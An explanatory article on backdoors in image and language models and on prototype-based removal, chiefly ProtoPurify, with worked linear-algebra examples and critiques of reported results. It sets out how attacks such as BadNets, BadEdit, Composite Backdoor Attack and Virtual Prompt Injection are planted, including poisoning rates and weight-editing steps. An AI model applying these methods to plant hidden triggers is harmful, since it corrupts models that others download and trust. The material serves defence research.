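# Prototype-based unlearning of backdoors, and how it can damage ordinary behaviour

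## Backdoors and what it means to unlearn one

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model otherwise works as its users expect, but the trigger makes it give an answer the attacker chose. A face-recognition system might admit a stranger, for example, or a language model might write a security hole into a program. The risk arises largely because most organisations that use a large model download it or pay somebody else to train it, and they rarely see the data that went into it.

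Prototype-based unlearning is one family of methods for repairing a model that has a backdoor. The defender estimates a typical pattern, or prototype, that backdoors leave in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in its internal activity, and then suppresses whatever matches it. The prototype is usually an average. The name is descriptive, not standard; researchers also use the terms purification, sanitization and projection, and these methods do not always remove the same thing. The suppressed pattern may also carry something the model needs for ordinary tasks, so suppressing it can damage normal performance. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, still lists removing backdoors without such damage as an unsolved problem.

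### How a backdoor gets in

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to some ordinary examples, change the labels to the answer they want (the target output or, in a classifier, the target class), and mix the altered examples with the rest. Since the trigger predicts the label perfectly, the model learns the association along with its real task.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) give a simple text example in *BadEdit*. They inserted the rare string "tq" into sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and set the labels of the altered sentences to negative. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the language model GPT2-XL on a mix of altered and unaltered sentences. Afterwards the model labelled more than 99% of the reviews containing "tq" as negative. But its score on an unrelated question-answering test fell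 by 29%, and with only 15 sentences to train on, the trigger worked 74% of the time.

The standard example of an image backdoor is the traffic-sign attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which targets a network that sorts US signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to pictures of stop signs and relabelled those pictures as speed limits. The trained network then classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a square as speed limits. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

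On signs without a sticker, the same network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor. A buyer tests the network on pictures held back from training, which have no yellow squares, and has no reason to add one. The buyer also can't try every possible trigger. Retraining the network for a related job may not remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained part of it on Swedish signs, it reached 74.9% accuracy on clean pictures but only 61.6% on pictures with the trigger.

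An attacker who holds the weights can insert a backdoor without training the model. BadEdit, an attack proposed by Li and colleagues, treats certain layers of a language model as a lookup table that maps one vector (a key) to another (a value), which influences the next words. The attacker computes the keys that the trigger produces in several different sentences, then searches for values that make the target output likely. The attacker then solves for a weight change that maps those keys to those values while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible. A second weight change, computed from the same sentences without the trigger, protects performance on the task. The procedure takes 15 examples and about two minutes, and the trigger then works nearly every time.

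### The attacks used in tests

Researchers test removal methods against a small set of attacks, four of which concern images. BadNets puts a fixed patch in the picture, such as the yellow square. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Blended attack, which mixes a second image k faintly into the whole input x, giving αk + (1 − α)x. With α = 0.2, every pixel is one fifth pattern and four fifths photograph. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the picture slightly along a smooth, fixed warping field, without adding anything to it. Human inspectors accepted 38.6% of the warped images as genuine, compared with 8.7% of the patched ones.

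The fourth, SIG, does not change any labels. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add a faint wave of light and dark stripes only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. Because the rest of the picture also supports the label, the network learns to rely less on the stripes, and the attacker has to alter many more images. In tests on handwritten digits, the attack weakened quickly once the altered share of the target class fell below a fifth.

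The four language-model attacks differ mainly in what counts as a trigger. BadNet is the text version of the patch attack, with a rare word such as "tq" as the trigger. BadEdit uses the same kind of trigger but plants it by editing weights. The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA), from Huang, Zhao and colleagues' *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), spreads trigger words over different parts of the prompt, such as "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the text to be classified. The backdoor activates only when all the trigger words are present, because the training data also include examples that pair an incomplete trigger with the correct answer. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack on an emotion classifier succeeded every time.

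Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) can be activated by a topic, without a special word. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained a model to respond to any question about Joe Biden as if the user had also asked for a negative description. They added 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the training data, and the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classes VPI as "triggerless", which is a slightly odd term because the topic acts as a trigger.

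### Forgetting a link, not a set of examples

"Machine unlearning" more often refers to deleting training data. For example, a person asks a company to remove their photographs, and the aim is a model that behaves as though it had never trained on them. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) distinguishes this from backdoor unlearning, where the model should forget the link from trigger to target output. The model should keep everything else, including its ordinary knowledge of the target class.

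A defender who receives a finished model usually has no poisoned examples to delete, and a backdoor planted by BadEdit never had a poisoned training set. Even when the examples are available, deleting their influence may not be enough. Yu points to studies in which unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning. The relevant test for a backdoor is therefore how the model behaves on inputs with and without the trigger.

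### Directions, projections and rank-one parts

Almost all the methods in this field rest on a few pieces of linear algebra. A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector b and applies a simple non-linear function φ, so that the output of layer i is

aᵢ = φ(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

These outputs are the layer's activations. A layer with 512 outputs turns every input into a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Properties of the input that the model represents and uses, such as fur or a hostile tone, often correspond to movement along a line in that space. Researchers call such a property a feature and the line its direction. A trigger can also have a direction. Gu and colleagues compared one layer's average activations on pictures with and without triggers, and found three groups of neurons that responded only to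 the trigger.

Weights allow the same treatment. One can write all the weights of a model as a single long vector θ and subtract one model from another. If two models have the same starting point, task data and training settings, and only one of them has the backdoor, the difference

v = θ(backdoored) − θ(clean)

is a backdoor vector. It should contain mostly what the attack changed. ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form*, averages many such vectors into a prototype. Averaging keeps what the vectors share and cancels what varies: the average of (4, 1) and (4, −1) is (4, 0). It does so regardless of whether the shared part has anything to do with backdoors.

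Researchers mostly compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and it ignores length. For (4, 3) and (3, 4), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

Projection, in the sense used here, removes the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction. If u is a vector of length 1, the matrix that does this is I − uuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Applied to an activation vector h, it gives h − (u·h)u. Suppose the defender's estimate of the trigger direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose an ordinary input without any trigger has the activations h = (5, 0), where the first number measures a useful feature. Then u·h = 3, and the result is

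(5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4).

The edit has removed everything along u, as intended, but it has also changed an input unrelated to the backdoor. The useful feature has fallen from 5 to 3.2, and the other coordinate has gone from 0 to −2.4. The same operation would have left h unchanged if the trigger direction had been (0, 1), perpendicular to the useful feature, and would have reduced h to zero if it had been (1, 0). The harm a projection does therefore depends on the angle between the removed direction and the features in use.

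Yu's general form, I − αUUᵀ, allows gentler versions. The columns of U are several perpendicular directions, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. With α = 0.5 and the single direction above, h becomes (4.1, −1.2). The defender can also apply a projection to a weight matrix W, replacing it with (I − uuᵀ)W, whose output has no component along u.

The remaining tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

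ΔW = λ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + λ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. Each part responds to a single input direction b and produces output along a single direction a, with strength λ. The a's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the b's. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of a part of strength 3, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), and a part of strength 1, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If a defender applies SVD to ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, they can weaken one suspicious part and keep the others. They can also apply SVD to a table of differences between triggered and clean activations to find the directions along which the trigger moves the activations most.

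### Measuring success

The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. Careful evaluators leave out inputs that belong to the target class, since a correct answer there would count as a successful attack. Clean accuracy (CDA or CA in some papers) is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Chat models do more than assign labels, so researchers often replace clean accuracy with the score on a general test such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

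Target-class accuracy is accuracy on clean inputs that truly belong to the target class. Average accuracy can hide a drop in it. In one version of the traffic-sign experiment, which used a picture of a bomb as the sticker, the backdoored network's average clean accuracy was 87.1%, about three points below that of a network trained without the backdoor. On speed-limit signs, the target class, its accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the other network. This harm came from planting the backdoor, before any attempt at removal. Collateral damage is any further loss of ordinary behaviour caused by the removal itself.

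A low ASR on its own proves very little. A model that answers every question with random characters has an ASR of zero. So does a classifier that can no longer recognise the target class, and in that case even clean accuracy may look tolerable: with ten classes of equal size, losing one entirely costs a tenth of the total, and with a hundred classes it costs a hundredth. Reese and colleagues therefore scored repairs by "fidelity", which multiplies two fractions:

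fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

A repair that ruins the model completely has a fidelity of zero. This penalty was needed on the programme's leaderboard for language models, where the entry with the lowest remaining ASR, about 0.41, had an MMLU score of 0.25, the level expected from guessing among four options. The top-ranked entry left the ASR at 0.66 but kept MMLU at 0.58. However, fidelity does not protect individual classes, since a repair that eliminates the attack but wipes out one class in ten would still score about 0.9.

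When a backdoor produces text, its measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which answers evaluators count as successes. One backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta, makes the model answer any request containing "Current Year: 2024" with "I am sorry. I can not help with that". A strict count includes only answers with that exact wording. Switching off 32 of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, lowers the strict ASR from almost 100% to 65%. But 58 of the 256 test answers now contain some variant of "We are sorry", and if every refusal counts, the ASR is still about 99%.

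Subtracting an estimated backdoor direction from the activations gives a much better strict ASR, below 5% at layer 20 of the same model. However, nearly 70% of the answers there are "Sorry. I can not help with that", which the strict definition doesn't count because of a two-word difference. A more demanding test measures how many triggered requests receive a good answer, relative to the share the model should manage normally. By that test, intervening at the best layer restores 46% of normal behaviour in Llama-2, where the strict count suggested 95%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, the figures are 28% and 75%. The strict count also favours layer 20 of Llama-2 over layer 11, although intervening at layer 11 yields about ten times as many good answers.

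These figures come from two fairly small models and one kind of backdoor, and another language model graded the answers, so the size of the gap may well differ elsewhere. In the same tests, both models began to refuse harmless requests that contained no trigger as more attention heads were disabled. Qwen's ordinary answers got worse from the second disabled head onward, while its strict ASR was still at 99%.

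## Building a backdoor prototype and removing it from the weights

ProtoPurify removes backdoors from large language models by editing their weights. In *Plato's Form*, Chen and colleagues propose it for a repair service that takes a customer's fine-tuned model, which might contain a backdoor, and returns a cleaned copy. The service does not see the training data or know the trigger, the target output or what the customer uses the model for. It does know which public base model the customer's model was fine-tuned from. It can therefore plant its own backdoors in copies of the base model, study how the weights change, and look for the same kind of change in the customer's model.

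### Subtracting a behaviour from a model

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that one can treat a behaviour as a vector of weight changes. They define a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained).

Anyone can then apply τ to another model of the same architecture by computing θ + λτ, where λ sets the strength. A positive λ adds the behaviour and a negative λ removes it.

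In one test, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and the share fell to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do as badly as possible on the toxic comments, eliminated toxic outputs but pushed perplexity above ten billion, which made the model useless. Adding a random vector of the same size changed neither the share of toxic outputs nor perplexity, so the direction of the change matters.

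Subtraction also worked on image classifiers. Ilharco and colleagues took eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and satellite pictures, and subtracted each task's vector from a large image model. Accuracy on the removed task fell from 64.8% to 19.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of classification task, that subtraction can unlearn one task when the others are irrelevant to it or contradict it. The guarantee does not extend to aligned tasks.

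A backdoor is also a behaviour, and Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, treated it in the same way: they worked with backdoor vectors, as ProtoPurify does. The difficulty is that a defender can't compute this vector for a submitted model, because nobody has supplied the clean counterpart. (A customer who had one would simply use it.) The defender can only compute the whole fine-tuning update, which *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) breaks down as

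Δθ = Δθ(clean task) + Δθ(backdoor).

Subtracting the whole update would remove the backdoor, but it would also remove the skill the customer paid for, leaving only the base model. The defender therefore has to estimate the backdoor term from another source.

Pawlak and colleagues tried the simplest option, borrowing the vector of a different backdoor. They merged ten fine-tuned image classifiers, one of which had a backdoor, and the attack succeeded on 84.0% of triggered pictures. They then subtracted the vector of a backdoor they had made themselves, with a plain white square as its trigger. This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 66.8% and clean accuracy by about 0.4 points. Against a strengthened version of the attack, the same subtraction lowered the ASR only from 99.99% to 99.83%. A borrowed vector evidently has something in common with an unknown backdoor, but subtracting a single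 one is a weak defence.

ProtoPurify instead averages many simulated backdoors. It uses the average only to help the defender decide which parts of the model's own update to shrink, and never subtracts the average from the model.

### Why an average might work

The method depends on different backdoors changing a model's weights in similar ways. Chen and colleagues made backdoor vectors from four attacks and five ways of placing a trigger, and compared them by cosine similarity. The average was about 0.5 between two backdoor vectors and about 0.27 between a backdoor vector and a clean one. Two unrelated vectors with a million entries would typically have a similarity of around 0.001, so both averages are well above chance. The second suggests that the pattern backdoors share overlaps with ordinary fine-tuning. Lin, Yu and colleagues, in *Backdoor Collapse*, likewise found that known and unknown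 backdoors cluster together inside language models.

A small calculation shows what averaging could achieve in ideal conditions. Suppose every backdoor vector has length 1 and consists of a part that all of them share and a private part perpendicular to everything else. If any two of the vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the average of n vectors has a similarity of

√(n / (n + 1))

to the shared direction. That gives 0.71 for one vector, 0.95 for ten and 0.99 for fifty, so ten should be nearly enough. Real backdoors are less obliging: in one test on emotion classification, the trigger still worked half the time with a prototype made from ten vectors, and 6% of the time with fifty. The private parts presumably have patterns of their own, which a small sample does not cancel.

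### Simulating backdoors and choosing a prototype

The defender first collects public datasets and known attacks. For each combination, they fine-tune two copies of the base model with the same training settings, one on the clean dataset and the other on the same dataset with poisoned examples added. For an attack such as BadEdit, they edit the weights instead. They adjust the attack until the trigger works nearly every time and the model still does its ordinary task well, since a half-learned backdoor would be a poor example.

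The backdoor vector is v = v_b − v_c, where v_b is the backdoored copy's change from the base model and v_c is the clean copy's. Chen and colleagues varied the triggers' positions so that the prototype wouldn't fit only one arrangement. Some simulated attacks had one trigger at the beginning, at the end or at a random position in the input. Others had two triggers, either both in the input or one in the input and one in the instruction.

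Next, the defender averages the vectors separately for each dataset. With nᵢ vectors from dataset i, the prototype is

pᵢ = (1/nᵢ) × (sum of the vectors v from dataset i).

The result is a small set of candidates, perhaps one from film reviews and another from pairs of questions. To choose between them, the defender computes the submitted model's update,

w = θ(submitted) − θ(base),

and picks the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to w. This comparison is slightly lopsided. The prototype has had a clean model's changes subtracted from it, but w still includes everything the submitted model learned, both the customer's task and the backdoor. A candidate could therefore win because its dataset resembles the customer's task and not because its backdoors resemble the attacker's.

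### Finding the layers to edit

ProtoPurify does not edit the model's lowest layers. These layers mostly handle basic features of language such as vocabulary and grammar, and changing them can make the output incoherent. Earlier work had also located backdoors mainly in the middle layers. The defender therefore looks for a boundary layer and edits the model only from there upwards.

For each layer l, the defender takes the matching pieces of the submitted model's update and the prototype and computes

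s_l = |cos(w_l, p_l)|.

Chen and colleagues found that these scores stay fairly level in the lower layers and then rise sharply. To locate the rise, the defender calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores in the lowest m layers. The boundary is the first layer that satisfies both

s_l ≥ μ + κσ and s_l − s_(l−1) ≥ εσ,

where κ and ε are settings the defender chooses. The score has to be well above the usual level for the lower layers, and it also has to have jumped since the previous layer.

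Suppose the lowest four layers score 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03. Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is 0.005. With κ = 3 and ε = 2, the boundary layer must score at least 0.04 and exceed the layer below it by at least 0.01. Suppose also that layer 5 scores 0.035 and layer 6 scores 0.06. Layer 5 fails the first condition, but layer 6 satisfies both, so the defender edits layer 6 and every layer above it.

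The real scores are about this small, running from roughly 0.02 to 0.14 in the example that Chen and colleagues plot. Even in the upper layers, then, the prototype is nearly perpendicular to the submitted model's update as a whole. Most of the update is unrelated to the prototype, and the defender is looking for a small part of it. The procedure put the boundary of the protected region at layer 4 for emotion classification and layer 6 for film reviews, so most of the 32-layer model remains open to editing.

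### Shrinking the suspicious parts

For each weight matrix W′ above the boundary, the defender subtracts the corresponding matrix of the base model to get the update ΔW. The defender then uses singular value decomposition to split ΔW into parts λᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ.

The number of parts depends on the fine-tuning method. Chen and colleagues trained their simulated models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of added low-rank weights. A LoRA update has only a few non-zero parts per matrix, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can produce thousands.

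The defender now needs to know which parts resemble the prototype. They take the prototype's entries for this matrix, arrange them as a matrix ΔP of the same shape, and give each part the score

cᵢ = |aᵢᵀ ΔP bᵢ|.

This amounts to feeding the part's input direction bᵢ into the prototype and measuring how much comes out along the part's output direction aᵢ. A high score means the prototype links the same input to the same output. The calculation ignores sign, so a part that does exactly the opposite of the prototype also scores high.

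The defender then computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores within the matrix and selects every part with

cᵢ ≥ μ + ησ,

where η is another setting. Each selected part has its strength λᵢ multiplied by (1 − α), and the rest keep theirs. With α = 1 the selected parts disappear completely, and Chen and colleagues recommend values between 0.9 and 1. Finally, the defender adds all the parts back to the base model's matrix.

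For example, suppose ΔW has four parts, with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. Part 1 carries the customer's task, part 2 carries the response to the trigger, and parts 3 and 4 are minor adjustments. For simplicity, each part affects a single diagonal entry, so ΔW has 4, 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The prototype ΔP has 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and these are also the four parts' scores. Their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is about 0.35, so with η = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.47, which only part 2 exceeds.

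| Part | Role | Strength before | Score | Strength after (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | customer's task | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 2 | trigger | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | minor adjustment | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 4 | minor adjustment | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Plain subtraction would have done more damage. To bring the trigger part down from 3 to 0.3, the defender would have to subtract three times the prototype, which would also take 0.3 from every other part. The task part would fall from 4 to 3.7, and part 4 would lose almost a third of its strength. ProtoPurify avoids this because it ignores small overlaps with the prototype, which fall below the threshold. The prototype's length doesn't affect the result, since doubling ΔP doubles both the scores and the threshold.

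When α is at most 1, the method also only shrinks changes already in the submitted model, so at worst a matrix returns to its values in the base model. Subtraction has no such limit and can move the weights away from both models.

Because the threshold is relative, it selects the parts of a matrix that most resemble the prototype, whether or not the matrix contains a backdoor. With four parts and η = 0.5, at least one part always exceeds the threshold unless all the scores are equal. ProtoPurify can therefore remove something from a clean model, although in Chen and colleagues' own tests this lowered accuracy by only about two points.

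A fixed threshold would not obviously be better. Chen and colleagues found average scores of 0.49 for clean fine-tuned models, 0.54 for models with the Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA), and 2.11 for models with BadEdit. A defender could easily spot BadEdit this way, but CBA's score is well within the normal variation of clean models. The small increase for CBA came almost entirely from the MLP blocks, which process each word's representation separately. The increase averaged 0.107 in those blocks and 0.004 in the attention blocks. Chen and colleagues suggest that a future version could edit the MLP blocks more strongly, but they have not tried it.

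### What the defender must have

ProtoPurify's most important requirement is a clean base model. The method works only on the difference between the submitted model and its base, so a backdoor already in the base is subtracted out at the start and returns when the defender adds the base back. The method can therefore repair a model that a dishonest contractor fine-tuned from a clean base, but not a public model released with a backdoor.

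The submitted model must also have the same architecture as the simulated ones, because the method compares weights position by position. A prototype made with Llama won't work on Mistral, which has different weight matrices. The defender therefore has to build a separate collection of simulated attacks for each architecture. With fifty vectors for each of five datasets, that means 250 pairs of fine-tuned models. The defender can do this once, in advance, and reuse the results for every customer whose model has that architecture.

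Researchers have started to move task vectors between different models. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports 240 combinations in which a vector from one image model removed a task from another. At full strength, accuracy fell by 35.2 points on the removed task, 4.5 on the general image test CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet. At half strength, the drops were 23.0, 1.0 and 1.7 points. Near-complete removal did much more damage, with the last eight points of forgetting lowering accuracy on a control task by 25 points. These experiments removed ordinary skills. A backdoor is a harder case because removing half of it may leave the attacker with a trigger that still works often enough to be useful.

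The simulated attacks should also resemble the real one, at least when only a few are used. Chen and colleagues compared prototypes made from ten randomly chosen vectors with prototypes made from ten vectors whose triggers matched the type of attack. For CBA on emotion classification, ASR was 37.2% with the random vectors and 6.7% with the matching ones. For BadEdit on film reviews, the figures were 31.9% and 8.2%. Clean accuracy was also higher with the matching vectors in every case. A service that has some idea of the likely attack can choose vectors to match, but the defence might be weaker against a new kind of trigger.

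### Results

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPurify on instruction-tuned versions of two open-weight models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used five classification datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), Emotion, CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing) and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset, they planted four kinds of backdoor: BadNet, BadEdit, CBA and Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI). When repairing a model, they left out all prototypes made from the dataset under test.

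The table gives averages over the five datasets, calculated from their individual results.

| Attack | Llama3-8B: ASR | Llama3-8B: clean accuracy | Mistral-7B: ASR | Mistral-7B: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0% → 8.4% | 87.7% → 85.0% | 86.7% → 12.0% | 85.4% → 83.9% |
| BadEdit | 89.1% → 9.2% | 65.0% → 70.3% | 96.4% → 9.4% | 70.8% → 66.4% |
| CBA | 99.9% → 9.7% | 92.6% → 89.3% | 93.6% → 14.0% | 91.4% → 88.8% |
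| VPI | 99.8% → 13.0% | 84.2% → 79.0% | 98.6% → 21.8% | 83.0% → 81.7% |

These are large reductions, and the model usually remains usable. The best single result is BadNet on MNLI with Llama3-8B, where the ASR fell from 100% to 1.6% and clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.1%. VPI is the hardest to remove, especially from Mistral-7B, where the ASR on MNLI was still 33.1% after the repair. Clean accuracy rises in the BadEdit row for Llama3-8B because the attack had damaged the model and the repair undid some of that damage.

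Chen and colleagues overstate their results when they summarise them as an ASR below 10% and an accuracy loss of less than 3%. The ASR is below 10% in only 16 of the 40 classification tests, and some accuracy losses are well above three points. The clean accuracies are also a little uncertain, because another of their tables shows exactly the same ASRs for Llama3-8B on SST-2 but accuracies of 85.9% to 90.5%, compared with 91.3% to 93.8% in the main results.

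An ASR of 9% can include ordinary errors as well as successful attacks, because even a classifier without a backdoor sometimes gives the attacker's chosen answer by mistake. For example, a film-review classifier with no backdoor that mislabels 7% of positive reviews as negative would have an ASR of about 7% for the target "negative". Chen and colleagues do not report this baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining ASR comes from the attack.

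They also ran six other defences on the same models:

- Wanda deletes weights that contribute little on ordinary inputs.
- Plain fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data.
- Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) does the same while making the model imitate the internal activity of a clean one.
- BEEAR looks for shifts in the model's activations that cause bad behaviour, and trains the model to resist them.
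- CROW trains the model to keep its activations consistent from one layer to the next.
- LETHE merges the model with a small clean one and adds relevant facts to the prompt.

Across all 40 tests, ProtoPurify averaged an ASR of 12.2% and a clean accuracy of 80.5%, down from 82.5% before the repair. BEEAR had the lowest ASR of the other six methods, at 16.1%, but its clean accuracy was 74.3%. It sometimes did about as well as ProtoPurify. For VPI on Emotion with Llama3-8B, BEEAR reached an ASR of 12.8% and an accuracy of 88.3%, against ProtoPurify's 11.7% and 86.1%. The other methods tended either to keep the model's accuracy but leave the backdoor working, as NAD often did, or to suppress the backdoor but ruin the model, as plain fine-tuning often did.

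The comparison with plain fine-tuning may be unreliable. On QQP, where random guessing would be right about half the time, the fine-tuned Llama3-8B had an accuracy of 2% after one attack. It had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form, which may reflect the training setup more than the value of fine-tuning as a defence. The fine-tuning results for SST-2 are also identical for the two models in all eight entries, to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error. ProtoPurify's advantage over BEEAR is smaller but probably a better guide to how much the method adds.

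The tests on conversation are in some ways more impressive. Chen and colleagues used their prototypes from classification tasks, unchanged, on chat models with three kinds of backdoor, VPI, DTBA and AutoPoison. DTBA spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation, and AutoPoison corrupts the examples from which a model learns to follow instructions. Neither was among the four attacks used in the classification tests, so the models with these two backdoors differed from the simulated ones in both task and attack.

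| Attack on chat | Llama3-8B: ASR | Llama3-8B: clean accuracy | Mistral-7B: ASR | Mistral-7B: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTBA | 59.5% → 8.5% | 81.0% → 80.5% | 77.0% → 6.0% | 55.0% → 87.5% |
| AutoPoison | 80.0% → 6.5% | 99.9% → 95.5% | 82.7% → 8.0% | 99.9% → 96.0% |
| VPI | 99.0% → 8.0% | 97.5% → 94.5% | 100.0% → 9.0% | 99.0% → 95.0% |

ProtoPurify's six ASRs are all below 10%, which is better than in classification. This is Chen and colleagues' strongest evidence that the prototype captures something general about backdoors, and not just about labelling sentences. BEEAR's ASR was within about three points of ProtoPurify's in five of the six cases, and slightly lower in two of those. The exception was VPI on Mistral-7B, where BEEAR left an ASR of 28.0%. However, Chen and colleagues class BEEAR as requiring some knowledge of the attacker's target output, which ProtoPurify does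 not need.

Once the prototypes exist, ProtoPurify takes five to ten minutes per model, because it involves no further training. Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning, NAD and LETHE each take hundreds of minutes. An attacker who knows about ProtoPurify and amplifies the backdoor in advance gains little, because the edit still removes a modestly amplified backdoor, and amplifying it further ruins the model's ordinary answers.

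## How task knowledge gets into the prototype

ProtoPurify shrinks whatever in a submitted model resembles its prototype, so it targets any ordinary skill that ends up in the prototype along with the backdoor. Skills get in easily because the defender simulates a backdoor by fine-tuning a model on a real task with some poisoned examples mixed in. The resulting update contains both the task skill and the backdoor.

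Averaging does not separate the two. Suppose the update of the i-th backdoored copy is

t + s + rᵢ,

where t is what the copy learned about the task, s is the change that backdoors have in common, and rᵢ is peculiar to that copy. Averaging many such updates cancels most of the rᵢ and leaves t + s. ProtoPurify builds each prototype from a single dataset, so every update in the average contains nearly the same t. In an ordinary poisoning attack t may well be larger than s, since most of the training examples are clean. This is why the defender also trains a clean copy each time and subtracts its update.

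In the previous section's four-part example, only the trigger part scored high enough for ProtoPurify to shrink it. Now suppose t stays in the prototype, so that the task and trigger parts both score 0.9 and the two minor parts score 0.1. The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so with η = 0.5 the threshold is 0.7. The task and trigger parts both exceed it, so with α = 0.9 ProtoPurify shrinks the trigger part from 3 to 0.3 and the task part from 4 to 0.4.

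A contaminated prototype can also miss the backdoor. If the task part scores 0.9, the trigger part 0.3 and the minor parts 0.1, the threshold is about 0.51. The high task score raises the threshold above the trigger's score, so the repair removes the customer's task and leaves the backdoor at full strength.

### Leaving out the subtraction

Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B. They built one set of prototypes from the backdoored copies' whole updates and another in the usual way, by subtracting the clean copies' updates. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) followed by clean accuracy.

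| Dataset and attack | Before repair | Without subtraction | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, BadNet | 100.0% / 88.7% | 23.1% / 15.5% | 10.8% / 86.8% |
| Emotion, BadEdit | 82.1% / 53.4% | 7.6% / 24.4% | 10.1% / 49.2% |
| Emotion, CBA | 100.0% / 93.8% | 0.0% / 6.0% | 6.3% / 90.2% |
| Emotion, VPI | 98.8% / 94.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.7% / 86.1% |
| SST-2, BadNet | 100.0% / 95.4% | 73.5% / 79.0% | 9.3% / 90.5% |
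| SST-2, BadEdit | 93.2% / 95.1% | 45.9% / 81.8% | 9.3% / 85.9% |
| SST-2, CBA | 100.0% / 95.7% | 52.1% / 83.4% | 4.4% / 89.1% |
| SST-2, VPI | 100.0% / 96.4% | 59.9% / 80.6% | 16.3% / 88.0% |

(The table for this experiment prints 46.1% for the last accuracy on Emotion. That must be a misprint, because the main results have 86.1% and the average that Chen and colleagues give for the four attacks works only with the higher figure.)

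The contaminated prototype did not produce a usable repair on Emotion or SST-2. On Emotion, it left the model unable to do the task. After the VPI repair, the model never gave either the right label or the attacker's, so it had probably stopped producing labels at all. On SST-2, the model still classified about four reviews in five correctly, but the trigger worked between 46% and 74% of the time.

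If Chen and colleagues again left out prototypes made from the dataset under test, the prototype that ruined emotion classification came from a different task. It would have contained what the two tasks share, such as reading an instruction and replying with a single label. The damage on SST-2 may be milder because the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B can probably judge film reviews fairly well before any further training, so losing part of the update does less harm.

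An accuracy of zero is still surprising, because the edit can only move a matrix back towards the base model, which would presumably label some emotions correctly. Undoing only part of the fine-tuning may leave the model less accurate than undoing all of it, because the protected lower layers keep their fine-tuned weights and the layers above no longer match them.

An experiment with a different method also produced both kinds of failure. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that describe pictures, and compared the main directions of a backdoored model's weight update with those of clean fine-tuning. Most of the directions nearly coincided, at angles below 30°, but a few were almost perpendicular, at more than 70°. Removing those few directions eliminated all six attacks tested.

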